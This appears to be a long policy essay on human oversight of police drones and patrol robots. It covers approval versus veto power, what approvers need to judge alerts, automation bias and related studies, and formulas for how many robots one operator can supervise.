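Wilson, Swana and colleagues would drop the loop metaphor. In *Humanwashing* (2026), they argue that the phrase "human in the loop" reassures people about a system without telling them what the human does. They compare it to greenwashing, in which companies use words to make a product look environmentally sound. They also cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which humans and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone, so adding a person does not necessarily improve the result.

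Wilson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of loop in their argument about the metaphor. In a control loop, information flows from the sensors and instructions flow back to the machine. In an information loop, someone is only told what is going on, as when a colleague promises to keep you in the loop and expects nothing from you. Wilson and colleagues think that people confuse the two, so that a person who only receives information seems to have control. They add that most decision systems contain neither kind of loop, because information goes in, a decision comes out, and nothing returns to where it started.

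They make an exception for remotely supervised robots, where the loop is real. A pilot who steers a drone, watches the video and steers again is in a control loop. The term therefore fits the piloting of a police robot, but piloting is the part that matters least for the rule. Choosing the address is an ordinary decision, in which an alert comes in and a flight results. An officer who flies every drone by hand to whatever address the software supplies is in the loop in the engineer's sense, but has not chosen where any of the drones go.

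DiNapoli objects to the term because the answer depends on how one draws the loop, as it did for Omaha's gunshot reviewer. He also objects that the term sets no minimum standard, since a human asleep at the controls is as much in the loop as one who is awake. The term also draws attention away from people who made earlier choices. When the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, the US Navy blamed the crew, but federal investigators found that the design of the ship's steering system had made the crew's errors more likely.

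He would replace the loop with a standard of "meaningful human control" over the whole system, including its design and testing. For police robots, that standard would cover whoever sets the alert thresholds and places the docks. However, "meaningful" is no more precise than "reasonable" in the Policing Project's rule. Baum and Laux's distinction is narrower, but an inspector can check it by leaving a recommendation unanswered and seeing whether the drone takes off. It makes sense to keep the loop terms for that one question and write separate requirements for everything else the critics want.

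### Choosing between approval and a power to stop

Requiring prior approval delays every deployment, including the good ones. A power to stop deployments avoids that delay, but it works only if somebody notices a mistake before the harm is done. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls in-the-loop control the strongest and slowest kind. It warns that approvals become rubber-stamping under a heavy load, and that monitoring depends on people who also become less vigilant over time. It recommends combining the two approaches according to the stakes.

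For case A, the gunshot alert, published response times show roughly how much delay an approval would add. In Chula Vista, an officer listens to 911 calls live and decides whether to launch a drone, and the police report an average response time of 97 seconds. A human decision is therefore compatible with a fast response, although the average overstates the programme's speed because it covers only the 17,170 flights, out of more than 25,000, in which the drone arrived before patrol officers. Government Technology's analysis of urgent calls in 2024 found an average of about 3.5 minutes for drones and nearly 8 for patrol units.

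A 10-second approval would make a 97-second response about 10% longer, and a 60-second approval would make it 62% longer. Cree reports that Tucson's drones should arrive in two to three minutes, so a 60-second approval would make their responses a third to a half longer. But the delay is better compared with the drone's lead over the next responder, since arriving first is the main reason to send it. In FAA's *Drone Debrief*, a former officer from Pearland, Texas, says that drones there arrive 3 to 6 minutes before officers. Motorola Solutions' guide describes a Swedish trial in which drones carrying defibrillators arrived before the ambulance in 64% of cases, by a median of 1 minute 52 seconds.

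| Programme | Drone's lead | Share lost to a 10-second approval | Share lost to a 60-second approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chula Vista, urgent calls in 2024 | About 4.5 minutes | 4% | 22% |
| Chula Vista, life-threatening calls, police records | 2.4 minutes | 7% | 42% |
| Pearland, former officer's estimate | 3 to 6 minutes | 3–6% | 17–33% |
| Swedish defibrillator drones | 1 minute 52 seconds | 9% | 54% |

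A 10-second approval is a minor delay in every row, but a 60-second approval is a serious one, and for the defibrillator flights it could be deadly. According to Motorola Solutions, the chance of surviving cardiac arrest falls by ten percent with each minute. These flights are the best candidates for a standing authorization, because a minute matters most and the drone is going to help a patient rather than to watch anyone. A camera over a shooting can guide officers to a victim but can't treat the wound, so a minute's delay probably does less harm there, though nobody seems to have measured it.

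The table counts the full approval time as added delay, which often overstates the delay. In Omaha the pilot already takes about 20 seconds to launch, and a 10-second decision might fit inside that. Agencies could also prepare the drone while the human decides. In Sterling Heights, Michigan, drones deploy from their docks in as little as 20 seconds, according to FireRescue1's *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views* (2026). The dock could open and the rotors could start as soon as an alert appeared, but the drone would stay in the dock and film nobody unless the human approved the flight. A 10-second approval might then add nothing to the response time, and a 60-second approval would add about 40 seconds.

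Agencies should time the decision, from the moment the recommendation appears to the moment someone answers it. Headline response times are a poor substitute because they rarely make clear when the clock starts. CJTTEC describes Brookhaven's drones as often arriving within 70 seconds "once authorized", which may leave out the time the operator spends deciding. Forecasts are an even poorer substitute. Before its pilot programme, police in Oceanside, California, expected drones to cut the average response from around 5 minutes to between 60 and 90 seconds, KGTV reported. Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026) reports that the pilot halved response times for top-priority calls. If responses to those calls had also averaged around 5 minutes, the drones took at least a minute longer than forecast, as much time as a slow approval would have added.

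A power to stop the drone offers limited protection in case A. On a 97-second flight, the monitor has only that long to stop the drone before it films the address. Most gunshot alerts come without a caller, so the monitor usually knows no more during the flight than an approver would have known at the start. The video may show that the alert was false, but by then the drone has filmed the residents, and the monitor can only cut the flight short.

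It also helps to plan for times when nobody is paying attention. If an approver is absent, the drone stays in its dock and a victim may wait longer, while if a monitor is absent, the drone flies with nobody checking. The delay is worse when the drone carries a defibrillator, and the unchecked flight is worse when it carries a camera in response to a weak alert. Where a rule requires approval, an unanswered request should pass to another approver. If the drone launches anyway after a time limit, the agency has a veto window, even if its policy calls it approval.

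Delay hardly matters in case B, the patrol forecast, because the commander has hours to decide. Even if a 60-second approval did hold up the robot, it would take up only about 0.2% of an eight-hour patrol. Delay also hardly matters for scheduled drone patrols, because people can approve the schedule long before takeoff. Motorola Solutions reports that Lakewood, Colorado, flies such patrols over busy areas.

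A power to stop the robot would do little good when the problem is the choice of area, because nothing would prompt anyone to use it. A monitor can see from the video that a robot is stuck or has hit someone, but not whether the police had a good reason to send it there.

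## What makes an approval meaningful, and how often people catch bad recommendations

Requiring a person to approve the algorithm's recommendation before police send the robot helps only if that person refuses bad recommendations. Doing so takes much more than a way to reject them.

### What an approver needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and derive from that what an overseer needs. The overseer must have an action available that would avert the risk (causal power), know when to take it (epistemic access), be able to carry it through (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions). Sterz and colleagues treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as the same thing, so these conditions help define the "meaningful human oversight" that the Policing Project's provision aims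 for.

An overseer lacks causal power if the only choices are "pseudo-options", which seem to influence the system but make no difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work. In a drone programme, refusing would be a pseudo-option if the system then sent the same alert to other pilots until one accepted it. A refused alert should stay refused unless new information arrives. Sterz and colleagues accept that a real option can be unattractive, so a pilot who could refuse a gunshot alert but would hate having to explain it afterwards still has causal power.

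Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing and what intervening would do. It doesn't require certainty, but it may require social or cultural knowledge. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) applies a similar idea to small surveillance drones. In that paper, understanding the situation includes knowing whom a flight would affect and how those people would see it. An approver who knows the wind speed and battery level, but not that Friday prayers are about to end on the street below, lacks information the decision depends on.

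Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow through. Exhaustion can destroy it, and so can a job too uneventful for any normal person to stay focused on. An agency therefore can't meet this condition by ordering its approvers to concentrate.

The last condition, fitting intentions, is that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who has to hire the best candidates and also guard against unfair hiring, two duties that may conflict. A drone pilot would be in a similar position if the unit's budget depended on how many calls it reached first. The condition also excludes people who have the power and knowledge they need but use them badly, such as an approver who launches on every alert from one neighbourhood and dismisses the same kind of alert from another.

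Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge is "sufficient" because that varies with the context, so whoever writes the rule has to define it for each kind of deployment. They also argue that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. If so, an approver who had no way of knowing about the prayers is the wrong person to blame for the flight.

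*Keeping an Eye on AI*, which shares two authors with that paper, divides the conditions into smaller questions that are easier to check. To monitor a system, overseers need the relevant information to be available, and they need to notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need to be capable of acting, and the action has to be feasible at that moment.

The fireworks display shows why the finer division helps. Any of five failures could cause the same mistaken flight, and each needs a different fix. The city's event permit might be in a database that the drone software doesn't read. The software might show the permit in a tab that nobody opens. The approver might see it but assume that the detector can tell fireworks from gunfire. An approver who correctly suspects a false alarm might still have no authority to refuse a top-priority alert, or might have to ask a supervisor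 who takes three minutes to answer.

### Control without an approver

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different test in 2018, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* summarises. Their test for meaningful human control has two conditions. "Tracking" requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons, and "tracing" requires that its conduct can be followed back to a person who understands it.

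Sterz and colleagues describe what one person needs, while the tracking condition applies to people and machines together. Suppose the commander in case B is attentive, well informed and free to refuse, but the forecast ranks areas only by reported car break-ins. The commander can reject a bad area, but the ranking still ignores everything else people care about, and each omission does harm unless the commander happens to notice it. The tracking condition is therefore a reason to fix the forecast as well as train the commander.

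A deployment could also meet both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions without a person approving it. For example, defibrillator flights under a standing authorization might be responsive to the right reasons and traceable to the medical director who wrote the authorization.

Van Diggelen and colleagues accept this kind of advance control, but only if the people giving the instructions correctly anticipated the situations the machine would meet. In their example, a drone is programmed to photograph a village along a route that avoids sacred buildings. If it comes across a funeral procession that its instructions don't cover, the human may have lost meaningful control even though the drone is following those instructions. They conclude that advance control suits predictable settings. A cardiac arrest in a private house is fairly predictable in this sense, but a gunshot on a busy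 street isn't, because nobody can say months ahead who will be standing there.

The four conditions work better for a rule about approvals because an inspector can check them at a particular desk on a particular shift. The tracing condition is still worth borrowing. Few approvers will understand how an acoustic sensor places a sound on a map, so the agency should name somebody who does.

### What the approver's screen must show in case A

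No source here prescribes a screen for gunshot alerts, but the conditions imply most of its contents:

- **The source of the alert.** The approver needs to know what produced it, how long ago, whether a human reviewer confirmed it and whether anyone has called 911. Since most of Pueblo's gunshot alerts came without a call, the screen should state "no caller" outright. A blank field is too easy to miss.
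- **Its error rate.** This means how often past alerts of the same kind, in the same part of the city, turned out to be wrong. The agency has to count confirmed, false and unresolved alerts separately, because officers who find nothing haven't shown that nobody fired. Treating unresolved alerts as correct flatters the detector, and treating them as false is unfair to it.
- **The site.** A map should show how far off the location might be, along with any clinic, place of worship, school or permitted event under the flight path. Recent flights over the same address belong here too.
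- **The alternatives.** A patrol car may be two streets away, or a fixed camera may already cover the corner. If the sensors can't decide between two addresses, the approver should see both.
- **A real option to refuse.** Refusing should take no more steps than launching and should have immediate effect.

Sterz and colleagues offer some support for showing more than one address. They describe systems that propose a set of answers, with a known probability that the set includes the right one, and let a human choose. On some tasks, people who chose from such a set were more accurate.

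The approver has about ten seconds for all this if the drone is to keep its lead over patrol officers, so staff have to do the slow work beforehand. They can compile error rates monthly and load event permits each morning. The approver then reads four short lines for an ordinary alert and sees the exception first for an unusual one. A commander in case B has time to read several pages.

### Catches, misses and false refusals

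An approver can go wrong by approving a bad recommendation or refusing a good one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* therefore treats monitoring as a signal detection problem, in which the overseer collects clues until they justify stepping in. In *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) describe the aim for police as "appropriate reliance", which means neither accepting recommendations complacently nor rejecting them stubbornly.

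A hypothetical example shows how the two errors interact. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are bad, meaning that a well-informed approver would have refused them on the evidence available at the time. (A flight that finds nothing may still have been a good decision.) The approver catches 60% of the bad recommendations and wrongly refuses 10% of the good ones. That stops 30 bad flights and lets 20 through, but it also stops 95 of the 950 good ones. Of the 125 refusals, 30 are right, or 24%.

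This approver prevents 30 bad flights but also blocks 95 good ones. Ignoring the delay, the approver is worth having only if a bad flight does more than about three times as much harm as the loss of a good one. That could easily be true of a camera over a place of worship, but is very unlikely for a drone carrying a defibrillator.

An approver could catch more bad recommendations by becoming stricter, but would also refuse more good ones. Under the standard signal detection model, an approver with the same ability to tell good from bad would have to refuse about 24% of good recommendations to catch 80% of bad ones. Better information could help the approver catch more bad recommendations without refusing more good ones.

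| Approver | Bad flights stopped | Bad flights let through | Good flights refused | Share of refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 50 | 0 | No refusals |
| Refuses 12.5% at random | 6 | 44 | 119 | 5% |
| The approver in the example | 30 | 20 | 95 | 24% |
| Equally able but stricter | 40 | 10 | 232 | 15% |
| Better informed and no stricter | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |

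The approver who refuses at random and the one in the example both reject 125 recommendations out of 1,000, so an agency that reports a 12.5% override rate as proof of oversight could have either one.

The share of refusals that are right also depends heavily on how good the software is. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations were bad, the approver in the example would catch 6 and wrongly refuse 99 good ones, so about 94% of the refusals would be mistakes. The approver would be as skilled as before, but supervisors looking at the record would probably tell the approver to refuse less often, and the approver would probably agree.

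### What happens when people review recommendations

In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen published an experiment in which laypeople predicted how criminal defendants would behave, with or without an algorithm's risk score. People who saw the score predicted less accurately than the algorithm did alone. Seeing the score also led them to raise their predictions of risk for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants. *Keeping an Eye on AI* cites Green and Chen's work as evidence that human oversight can add errors and biases.

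The usual explanation for poor review is automation bias, in which people follow a system's bad advice or miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Researchers have documented it extensively in aviation and health care. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is most likely with a reliable system, since it makes sense for people to turn their attention elsewhere when the system is nearly always right. If nothing goes wrong for long enough, this becomes a habit that psychologists call "learned carelessness".

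Experience may not protect people from this. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of recruiters working with AI of differing quality. The more experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but with higher-quality AI they performed worse than inexperienced colleagues. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel". Recruiters don't work under a dispatcher's time pressure, but the finding is a reason not to assume that pairing a veteran pilot with an excellent detector will give the best results.

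Public officials may accept predictions more readily when they match a stereotype, which Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call selective adherence. In experiments in the Netherlands, they gave people a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were no more inclined to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. But they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This effect did not appear when Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with civil servants shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert.

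Judging a teacher's file is very different from launching a drone, but selective adherence would be particularly harmful in case A. An approver could receive identical alerts from two neighbourhoods, scrutinise one and approve the other with little thought. The overall catch rate might look respectable even if one neighbourhood received nearly all the mistaken flights.

In the experiment closest to robot dispatch, reported in *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen asked 124 serving Dutch police officers where they would go to cut off suspects fleeing from a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each scenario, the officers chose between two places, and a mock AI system similar to one the Dutch police were developing recommended one of them. The researchers already knew from interviews with other officers which place matched professional instinct,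 such as the one near the highway for the cash-machine robbery. They varied at random whether the AI recommended the instinctive place and whether it explained its recommendation, and collected 294 responses.

Advice that matched officers' instinct scored about 5.3 for trust on a seven-point scale, while advice that went against it scored about 4.9, still above the midpoint. Officers who trusted the advice more were more likely to follow it, but Selten and colleagues' estimate of that effect implies that a gap of 0.4 points would change the odds of following the advice by only about 10%. Their conclusion that officers follow AI when it confirms what they already thought is stronger than these results support.

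The experiment also doesn't show how often officers catch errors. Neither place was the wrong answer, so overriding the AI can't be counted as catching a mistake. Each officer also saw at most three recommendations from an unfamiliar system, which is too few for learned carelessness to develop. The pattern of agreement does carry over. Selten and colleagues worry that officers won't correct an error that fits their own biases. If they are right, approvers are least likely to catch a false gunshot alert when it comes from a street where they expect shootings.

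Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, come closer to measuring a catch rate, on a task much like case B. Twelve retired Dutch officers and 180 online workers chose where to send a police patrol. In each of eight rounds, participants had three minutes to read investigation notes, pick a crime hotspot, see the AI's pick and make a final choice. They gained points for right answers and lost them for wrong ones.

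By design, the AI was right in four of the eight rounds and the notes pointed to the right answer in five. The officers chose correctly about four times on average and the online workers about three. So the officers did about as well as they would have by accepting every recommendation, and the online workers did worse.

This result is a warning more than an estimate, because the AI was wrong half the time, which is very different from being wrong 5% of the time, and twelve officers aged 65 to 70 are a small and unusual sample. The researchers also had to decide which hotspots counted as correct, since, as they acknowledge, nobody can prove that a hotspot is correct in real life. A commander in case B has the same difficulty. Unless the agency can establish that a patrol area was a bad choice, it can't calculate a catch rate for patrol recommendations and will have to judge the commander's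 reasons instead.

Reviewers may also not know how badly they are doing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that wrote software. The share of defects they detected varied widely from task to task, but their confidence hardly changed. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the hidden defect.

The same failure could happen at a drone desk, although a programmer can run a test and a drone approver can't replay the gunshot. The approver might open the map, check the airspace and the battery, read the address aloud and launch. These steps feel like checking the recommendation, but they couldn't have revealed the fireworks permit. An agency should therefore be wary of treating mouse clicks, time spent on the screen or the approver's own confidence as signs that they reviewed the recommendation.

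Nobody seems to have measured how often police approvers catch bad recommendations for drones and patrol robots. The studies with police officers used mock systems and short tasks, and the evidence from long-term use comes from other professions. An agency that wants to know its own rate will have to test it, for example by mixing deliberately wrong recommendations in with the real ones.

### Explanations

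The most popular remedy is to add explanations to the software's recommendations, but it has the weakest record in policing. Selten and colleagues tested short explanations in everyday language, the kind earlier research had found most persuasive. An explanation might be, for example, that robbery suspects often flee by the highway. Officers noticed that the explained recommendations contained more detail, but didn't trust them significantly more. A larger sample might have revealed a small effect.

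Mehrotra and colleagues compared text, pictures, a combination of the two and no explanation at all. None of the formats helped the retired officers or the online workers to rely on the AI when it was right and ignore it when it was wrong. The retired officers reported more trust when they saw text and pictures together, averaging 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, against 41 for the other formats. With only about three officers in each group, that gap could be due to chance. If it is real, it is worrying, because the officers trusted the AI more without making better decisions. Some of the online workers said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they went with the AI because checking it was too much work.

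Selten and colleagues cite some research in which explanations helped people spot an algorithm's mistakes and some in which they persuaded people to follow bad advice. The effect plausibly depends on what the explanation contains. "The sensors detected three loud bangs" supports launching, while "Two of the last five alerts from this corner were fireworks" gives the approver a reason to hesitate. Most explanations are of the first kind, since they set out why the software made its recommendation. The approver has more need of facts that would show the recommendation is wrong, so the screen should include the error rate and the event permits even if it leaves out the software's reasoning.

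### Judging first

People who see a recommendation before forming a view tend to drift towards it, an effect called anchoring. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high risk score and then gives more weight to whatever in the file agrees with it. Making people think about the case for a while before they decide seems to reduce anchoring somewhat, but also to make them like the system less. A stronger version of this remedy withholds the recommendation until the person has made a judgment.

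The evidence for having people choose before they see the AI's recommendation is weaker than the reasoning behind it. Participants in the patrol experiment by Mehrotra and colleagues always chose a hotspot before seeing the AI's choice, and they still did no better than if they had accepted every AI recommendation. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the AI's choice first, so participants might have done even worse without this safeguard. Half of the retired officers wrote that they had followed their own reasoning before looking at the AI's recommendation, so at least they seem to have used the chance to decide for themselves.

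Kaya and Bogers found contrary evidence when they analysed 58,765 recruiting jobs from April 2023 to July 2025 at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, recruiters could review a list of AI-recommended candidates or skip it and search the database themselves. Recruiters who searched alone produced lists that were fairer to both genders than the AI's. The fairest lists came from recruiters who reviewed the AI's suggestions first and then searched for more candidates.

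The study was unusually realistic because the recruiters were professionals doing their real jobs. But they chose when to look at the AI's list, partly based on how hard the job seemed, so the vacancies in the two groups may have differed from the start. Gender balance is also different from catching errors. The second search, which took recruiters beyond the AI's list, may explain the result more than the order of the steps does.

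In case B, an agency can get both benefits in a few minutes. The commander could write down two or three candidate areas before opening the forecast, compare the lists, and then consider at least one area that appears on neither. This guards against both anchoring and overlooking what the software left out.

Case A allows much less of this, because without the alert the approver has nothing to judge. The software could still show the evidence a few seconds before the words "launch recommended", or leave those words out. With only "loud bang, no caller, street festival until ten" on the screen, the approver has to decide whether to launch, rather than mainly whether to object to a flashing launch button.

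### Giving reasons

Sterz and colleagues hypothesize that requiring approvers to justify their decisions could help, because people who expect to explain themselves may pay closer attention. They also warn that if a person has to file a report only after overriding the system, and doubts that the explanation will satisfy anyone, it may feel safer to accept the system's recommendation.

Many well-meant rules would create this problem. For example, an agency might require a pilot to explain why no drone went to a reported shooting, but not why one did. Each refusal then takes slightly more work than an approval. An agency should ask for a reason either way and make both equally quick to give. In case A, that might be one tap on a short list ("caller confirms", "known event", "officer already there"). Case B calls for a written sentence or two.

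Approvers who must select a reason for each launch can come to do it as automatically as clicking an "approve" button. If they select the first reason on the list for 95% of launches, they have probably stopped considering the others.

### Training

Training could in principle support all four conditions. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who had seen a system's errors in training got better at spotting them later, but they also report that the benefits of training have been inconsistent across studies. The exposure to errors is the promising part. A pilot who has only seen demonstrations in which the detector works has learned to trust it, but listening to recordings of fireworks, backfiring cars and real shots, and seeing which ones the detector got wrong, would teach the pilot something about when to doubt it.

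Skills also fade. Mitchell and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an irony of automation in which the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are to step in. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations teach people to recognise their own fatigue, rotate them to protect their attention and preserve the underlying skill. Drone staff could keep in practice through regular shifts of listening to live calls and choosing flights without recommendations, as Chula Vista's officers already do. Separate workload data is needed to determine how long a shift an approver can sustain.

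### Changing the interface and closing the circle

An interface can make review less tedious, but it can't fix every problem with the work. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, eight tutors on a university statistics course spent three months reviewing conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. They found the task repetitive and lonely, and they couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything.

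The researchers then changed the interface. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to focus on made the work more stimulating, and a feature for sharing cases with other tutors gave them a sense of company, which they valued. But the tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered. The researchers conclude that no screen design can make up for this if the organisation never tells overseers what came of their work. The study provides limited evidence about live dispatch because it involved eight tutors reviewing old conversations, and it measured how the work felt, not how many errors they found. The point about feedback is still strong, because approvers can't learn to tell good alerts from bad without finding out which were which.

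Feedback is especially lopsided in a drone programme. After a launch, the approver watches the video and usually learns within minutes whether there was anything to see. After a refusal, there is no video. The approver gets no credit for refusing a false alert, but a sergeant may complain angrily if the alert was real. Over a few months, an approver could learn from this that launching is safe and refusing is dangerous, whatever the actual error rates are.

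The agency can correct some of this by following up on refusals. When patrol officers attend an alert that an approver declined, the dispatch system can send that approver their findings, including the many cases where they found only spent fireworks. When nobody attends, the agency can settle some cases by later checking 911 calls, hospital reports and shell casings. The same records would supply the error rate for the approver's screen. The agency can't calculate that rate accurately if it only learns what happened after flights it approved.

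## How many robots one person can oversee

A human-in-the-loop rule requires a person to approve each deployment, but it does not limit how many deployments that person handles at once. An agency could assign every drone in the city to one pilot and still comply, because the log would show a human approval for each launch. But a pilot who was watching a stabbing on one screen would spend only a second on each of the other approvals, and would not notice a drone that had stopped over the wrong garden.

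Some real staffing is close to this. Skydio's *Scaling DFR* (2026), a webinar for police agencies, describes a night shift in Las Vegas with two pilots for more than thirty drone docks. Sujoy Banerjee, a product director at the company, said sickness or holidays could leave only one pilot.

### Estimating the number

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively "fan-out". The usual estimate uses two measurements. Neglect time is how long a robot can run acceptably without human attention, and interaction time is how long a person must attend to it before leaving it alone again:

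number of robots = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot can run alone for 9 minutes after each 3 minutes of an operator's attention. In those 9 minutes, the operator can attend to three other robots for 3 minutes each. The formula gives 9/3 + 1 = 4 robots.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive this formula from the share of a person's time that each robot takes up. In this example, each robot takes 3 minutes in every 12, or a quarter of the person's time, so four robots take up all of it. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used the same approach to work out which mixed teams of robots one person could manage.

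A robot's neglect time, or how long it can be left alone, depends heavily on what counts as running acceptably. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that heads quickly towards its target and into a dead end, which looks effective until it has to back out. Similarly, a police drone could fly well while hovering over the wrong house for twenty minutes. An agency that measured only flight reliability would get a very long neglect time and might conclude that one pilot could run dozens of drones. For a rule about human control, neglect time should end when a person ought to reconsider what the robot is doing, for example because the caller is safe or the man it is following has gone home.

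### Waiting for attention

The basic formula assumes that the operator turns to each robot the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that robots spend waiting:

number of robots = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each 3-minute interaction comes after an average wait of 1.5 minutes, the example becomes 9/4.5 + 1 = 3.

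A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of wait by having 12 people, most with military or piloting experience, supervise four simulated military drones. Everyone completed an easier and a harder 30-minute session. When participants knew about a problem but were busy, the drone waited 35 seconds on average. When they hadn't noticed the problem, it waited 264 seconds. Once they turned to the drone, they took another 82 seconds to deal with it.

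Including the waits lowered the predicted number of drones one person could oversee by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software helped. The 36% drop came from the most automated version, in which the computer acted unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds, a human-on-the-loop arrangement that is supposed to save attention. In another version, the computer warned of busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. Participants focused so much on perfecting the schedule that they neglected drones that needed immediate attention.

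Only three people used each version, so the comparison between versions is shaky. The long unnoticed waits are more informative because they accounted for most of the waiting in both the easier and harder sessions. At a drone desk, a 264-second lapse would be longer than many flights to an emergency.

Cummings and Mitchell meant their formula as an upper limit, but even that limit may be too high. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested the two most common formulas and found that both overestimated how many robots people could handle. They argue that this happens because neglect time mixes up how long a robot can manage alone with how long its operator thinks it can. If the operator in the example doesn't trust the robot and checks it after 5 minutes instead of 9, the basic formula gives 2.7 robots, not 4. An operator who trusts the robot too much will return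 after it is already in trouble.

The basic formula also leaves the operator no idle time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance got significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. At a quarter of the operator's time per robot, three robots would take up 75%, so only two would stay under that threshold. An agency could therefore use the same measurements to justify four, three or two robots, depending on how much waiting and strain it counts. An agency that cites the formula should publish the version it used and the times it entered.

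### Why averages hide the worst moments

Even a correct average does not show how often robots need help at the same time. Suppose each of four robots needs attention a quarter of the time, independently of the others. When one of them needs attention, there is a 58% chance (1 − 0.75³) that at least one of the other three does too.

Over a whole shift, no robot would need attention 32% of the time, or about 19 minutes in an average hour. Two or more would need attention at once 26% of the time, or about 16 minutes an hour.

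Emergencies make this worse because they don't arrive independently. Fireworks on New Year's Eve can set off gunshot detectors all over a city, and a network failure can cut off every drone at the same moment. Banerjee said that crime does not come in "smooth waves" and that a pilot may face three high-priority incidents at once.

Suppose the four robots each need attention 80% of the time during one hour in ten and 19% of the time otherwise, which still averages about 25%. If their needs were independent and steady at 25%, three or more would need attention at once only 5% of the time. During the bad hour, that figure is 82%. An agency that checked only the monthly average could not tell these two cases apart.

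The inputs to the formula also change during an emergency. A pilot who takes manual control to follow a fleeing car can hardly look away, so the neglect time is close to zero and the formula gives a limit of one robot. But the pilot may already be overseeing three others, taken on an hour earlier when all four were hovering over quiet scenes.

### What happens when people monitor machines

Military research has tested much larger numbers. *GURU* (2026) describes field studies for OFFSET, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which one person supervised 100 robots of different types. But the supervisor's measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. DARPA was also studying swarms, whose members work on a shared mission, so one command can direct many robots. Four police drones at four unrelated calls have no shared mission, and the pilot has to understand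 each scene separately.

Switching between scenes is a further burden on the operator. *FleetScape* (2026) describes how separate camera feeds, maps and flight readings make it hard for operators to keep a coherent picture of a larger fleet. Better alerts may help. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had people monitor self-driving ground and aerial vehicles that ran into hazards. Alerts that participants could feel, with or without a visual signal, improved their awareness compared with visual alerts alone and did not add to their workload. But Wang and colleagues measured both with questionnaires, and people often misjudge how much they are missing. Alerts also help only with hazards that the software can detect, and few systems could detect that a flight was no longer justified.

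Overseers can perform as badly with too little to do as with too much. In an experiment published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. Their accuracy fell by 10 to 15% after about half an hour. Someone watching a patrol robot cross an empty car park has a similar job, so an agency should limit how long each person watches as well as how many robots they watch.

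Monitoring can fail badly even when one person has only one machine to watch. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The operator, who had spent about a third of the drive looking down towards a mobile phone, looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up with one second left.

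The board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about their complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one several months before the crash. Cameras inside the cars filmed the operators, but managers rarely reviewed the video.

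The comparison is imperfect because a police drone seldom needs someone to take over within six seconds, but an agency could easily reproduce the conditions the board criticised. Hundreds of uneventful flights can produce learned carelessness in a pilot, and a supervisor who sees no complaints has little reason to check whether the pilot is watching.

### The pressure to give each pilot more drones

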